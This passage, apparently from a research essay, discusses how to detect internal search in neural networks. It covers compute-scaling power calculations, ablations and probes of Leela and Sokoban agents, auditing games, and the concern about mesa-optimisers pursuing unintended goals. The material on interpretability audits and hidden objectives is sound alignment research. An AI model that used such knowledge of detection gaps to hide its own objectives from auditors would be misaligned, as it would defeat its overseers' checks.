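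n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2059) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,350

| Levels per condition | Chance of detecting a rise from 66% to 71% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 | 40% |
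| 1,000 | 67% |
| 1,350 | 80% |
| 2,240 | 95% |

A tester who used 100 levels per condition would miss the gain almost nine times in ten. Detecting a smaller gain of 2.5 points would take about 5,500 levels per condition.

The conventional 80% power is also too low for the well-designed test in the earlier table. At that power, a searching network that gains five points would look flat 20% of the time, which is already twice the assumed 0.1. With 2,240 levels per condition, the test would miss the gain 5% of the time, leaving about 5% for all the other reasons a searching network might not improve.

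Testing the same levels under both conditions requires fewer levels, because only those whose result changes affect the comparison. If extra compute turned 7% of levels from failures into successes and 2% from successes into failures, about 280 levels would give 80% power.

It also helps to report how large a gain the data could be consistent with, not just that the difference was "not significant". If a tester ran 1,350 levels in each condition and found identical success rates of around 70%, the 95% confidence interval would still extend to a gain of about 3.5 percentage points.

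### Budgets that stop too soon

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and evaluating language models, gives an extreme example of too small a budget. With the same prompts and scoring rule, the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics benchmark when it could write at most eight tokens and 93.18% when it could write 1,024. With the eight-token limit, almost every response ended before it reached an answer. A tester who compared eight tokens with nine would probably have found a flat result near zero.

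Ordinary benchmark budgets can also be too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget (or the top of its usual range) to the largest tested.

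| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
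| HealthBench, hard version (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget less than doubled, so the 0.3-point gain is little evidence of what ten times as much compute would do. The 0.3-point gain on HealthBench is much more convincing evidence of flat returns because the budget grew 625-fold. Even there, McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their procedure and don't rule out larger ones with other tools or another way of dividing the compute. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely.

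Curves can also level off for opposite reasons. On a long simulated cyberattack, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to stop improving because it could get no further, while the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score.

The rises in this study are not evidence of internal search either. On most benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so a model could raise its score by guessing more often. In half the runs, the model also learned after each submission whether it was correct, which amounts to an external search with a reliable checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

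### Taking compute away

Adding compute measures what more search would contribute. To find out how much a system depends on the search it already does, a tester has to reduce that search. In the earlier puzzle example, program A searched three moves ahead and program D looked up stored answers, and both solved 90 puzzles however long they ran. If a programmer limited A to searching one move ahead, its score would drop to 40. The programmer couldn't lower D's score this way, because D does no search.

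With a neural network, the tester doesn't know which computation to remove. Early exit, as in Leela's layer-by-layer tournament, removes everything after a chosen layer. Leela's playing strength then falls sharply, but so would that of a network that recognised patterns in more detail at each layer. The fall therefore shows that the late layers matter, but not what they do.

Stopping Leela at an early layer doesn't give a shorter version of the full network's deliberation, either. Sandmann and colleagues compared how each layer ranks the legal moves with the network's final ranking. Through the middle layers, the two rankings were almost unrelated. In one puzzle, early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, before the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. A program that deepens its search step by step can also switch moves,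 but its early choices usually predict its later ones much better than chance.

Ablation is more selective, because it disables a chosen component and leaves the rest running. The most useful ablations remove one kind of information and include a fair comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) erased the information each of a Sokoban agent's path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the channel recompute its value from the current board. The agent could still react to the current board but could no longer carry a plan forward in those channels. Erasing all 59 path channels hurt performance far more than erasing the 37 non-path channels, but part of the difference might have come from the larger number. So they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels.

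Sandmann and colleagues removed something much smaller, the single connection in Leela that carries information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. They tested this on forgotten puzzles where the right move still ranked first just before the final layer and where other tests had found look-ahead. Removing the connection knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles.

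Results like these show that a network depends on information about the future. To show that it searches, researchers would still have to explain how it uses that information to compare alternatives. An ablation that doesn't reduce performance is also hard to interpret, since another component may be performing the same function.

### Puzzles that punish greedy moves

A tester can also look for search without changing the compute, by choosing puzzles in which the obvious move is a mistake. In the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built, for example, pushing the nearest box onto its target earns a reward but makes the level unsolvable. A system that reliably avoids such traps isn't simply taking the best immediate reward, but it may be following a learned rule, such as never blocking a corridor while a box outside has to get through. If the system also avoids kinds of traps that it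 never met in training, such a rule is a less likely explanation, though a sufficiently general one could still work.

Failure is no easier to interpret. In 45.6% of Leela's forgotten puzzles, the best line of play ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's look-ahead works in the forgotten puzzles much as it does in solved ones, even though seeing it miss a mate in two would give someone good reason to think that it doesn't look ahead.

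They also considered whether the network was accurately reproducing bad training targets. It was trained to predict how often a tree search would visit each move, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits. The network was therefore failing at the task it was trained on, even though part of it had found the correct move.

### Probes, edits and failed searches for a plan

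Bush and colleagues propose a more direct procedure. Researchers use probes to look for information that a planner would need, check whether that information forms and improves as a plan would, and then edit it to see whether the system's behaviour changes as predicted. Success at all three steps is much stronger evidence of planning than any returns curve. The procedure also works without extra compute. They report evidence of planning in agents that run their layers only once per move, and in an agent that plays the maze game Mini PacMan.

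The edits need careful controls. When Bush and colleagues tried to steer the agent along a longer walking route, untrained probes succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across the five probes was 37.9 points. Testing only one random probe could have given a very misleading baseline.

Negative results from this procedure are much weaker evidence, as the Sokoban research shows. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the agent searches, partly because their probe for the value of each plan had failed. The 2025 study of the same trained network suggests that the probe failed because the network spreads something like a value along each route, as the strength of its activations, instead of attaching one to each plan.

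The later study also explains some of the earlier probes' weak results. Editing the agent's planned movements through a probe had changed its actions in at most 20.7% of cases. Editing the path channels directly raised this to 53.2%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also picked up channels that only vary with the plan, so the edits partly targeted the wrong channels. They add that the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and their test also included cases where it was.

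A test can miss something that another method, or the same method on other puzzles, would detect. Cruz found that disrupting the squares of the opponent's future moves had little direct effect on Leela's choice when those squares played no other part in the line, although a probe could read the moves from Leela's activations. He also found that the attention head most important to look-ahead in one type of puzzle mattered much less in others. In two types, disrupting any single head had little effect. A researcher who had studied only those two types might have reported that no attention head plays a special part in look-ahead.

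These cases support the warning from NicholasKees and janus that a probe finds candidates only in a format it can decode. The two also expect efficient searches to be especially hard to find, because a network that compresses its candidates into a compact code leaves fewer regularities to distinguish that code from noise.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a probe misses the plans of half of the networks that search, and finds nothing in 95% of those that don't. If the probability of search starts at 50%, a probe that finds nothing lowers it to 34%. That is stronger evidence against search than a flat curve from an untrained recurrent network, but much weaker than a flat result from a well-designed compute test.

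Researchers could measure how often interpretability methods miss an internal search by using auditing games as a positive control. In these games, which NicholasKees and janus mention, one team gives a network a known property and another team tries to discover it without being told what it is. If the second team regularly overlooked planted searches, its failure to find one in an ordinary network would be little evidence that the network has none.

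### What could certify absence

Certifying that a network does no internal search requires ruling search out, not just showing that it is improbable. One way to rule out search is to explain completely how the network turns inputs into outputs and show that no step compares candidates.

An account of how a network computes its outputs has to get both the outputs and the intermediate steps right. A printed list of perfect tic-tac-toe moves can agree with a minimax program in every position, so someone who described the program as a list could predict every move and still be wrong about how it works. To check an account, researchers have to change the intermediate steps it describes and see whether the output changes as expected.

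Researchers have come close to this for tiny networks. Taufeeque and colleagues cite very thorough explanations of models that do modular addition, or clock-style arithmetic. They believe their own description of the Sokoban agent is the most detailed for any network of its complexity, but it is still partial, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters. The 21 unexplained channels may not be idle, because they are among the channels that don't store paths, and erasing that group also lowered the solve rate. To certify that a network contains no search, researchers would have to explain every component that might contain one. Showing that search is present is much easier, because one well-understood mechanism is enough.

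The alternative is to prove from the network's layout, without testing its behaviour, that it cannot carry out the search in question. In the five-layer corridor network, information about a reward six cells away cannot reach the agent, so we can be certain that the network doesn't plan a route to it.

A proof of this kind applies only to the search it specifies. Leela's network has 109 million parameters. If each one multiplies a number once at each of the 64 squares, a pass involves about 7 billion multiplications. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 24.3 million lines of five moves. If scoring each line took at least 1,000 multiplications of its own, scoring them all would take at least 24.3 billion, so Leela couldn't do it in one pass. But this count wouldn't rule out scoring all 810,000 lines of four moves, or a search that considers only three promising lines.

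Fixed depth likewise rules out any search that needs more successive steps than the network has layers. NicholasKees and janus add that a transformer's layers don't share weights. A network that needed to score candidates at several stages would have to learn the scoring procedure separately for each stage, which makes some searches less likely to develop in training but doesn't rule them out. Neither argument applies to a search over a few constraints or threats, which might fit easily into a handful of layers.

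A proof that a network does no search of any kind would need a definition of search that covers every kind. Almost any network would count as searching under a loose definition, because choosing the highest of several scores is a common final step. If the definition were strict, the proof could succeed even though the network did something very similar to search that fell just outside it.

### Heuristics that imitate search

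NicholasKees and janus acknowledge that transformers might solve apparently search-like problems with a large collection of heuristics. It is unclear where heuristics end and search begins, or how much the distinction matters. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but someone could describe it as choosing between "up" and "down". A fixed-depth network can't run a search of unlimited length, so any search it learns has to be a cut-down version, which may itself consist of heuristics for proposing, scoring and discarding options.

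If a collection of heuristics chooses the same actions as a search in the same situations, its actions have the same consequences, so anyone worried about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should worry about both. On this view, certifying that a network contains no search would offer little reassurance, because the network could still steer towards outcomes that nobody intended.

Whether a system searches or relies on learned heuristics still matters, because heuristics may fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas a search with a sound model of the world can find actions that never appeared in the training data, including extreme ones. A search also needs a standard for scoring its candidates, and researchers might be able to locate and read that standard. A collection of heuristics may have no single objective. In that case, even if it behaved like a mesa-optimiser in every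 test, it would not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of one, which requires an objective represented inside the system.

Experiments can partly test how well a collection of heuristics imitates search. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to take its goal as an input, so the same machinery can pursue different goals. A tester could therefore change the goal, the obstacles or both, and see how competently the system adapts. Heuristics that adapted well to many such changes would pose much the same risks as a search. Heuristics that failed as soon as the goal changed would be less worrying, at least outside the situations they were trained on.
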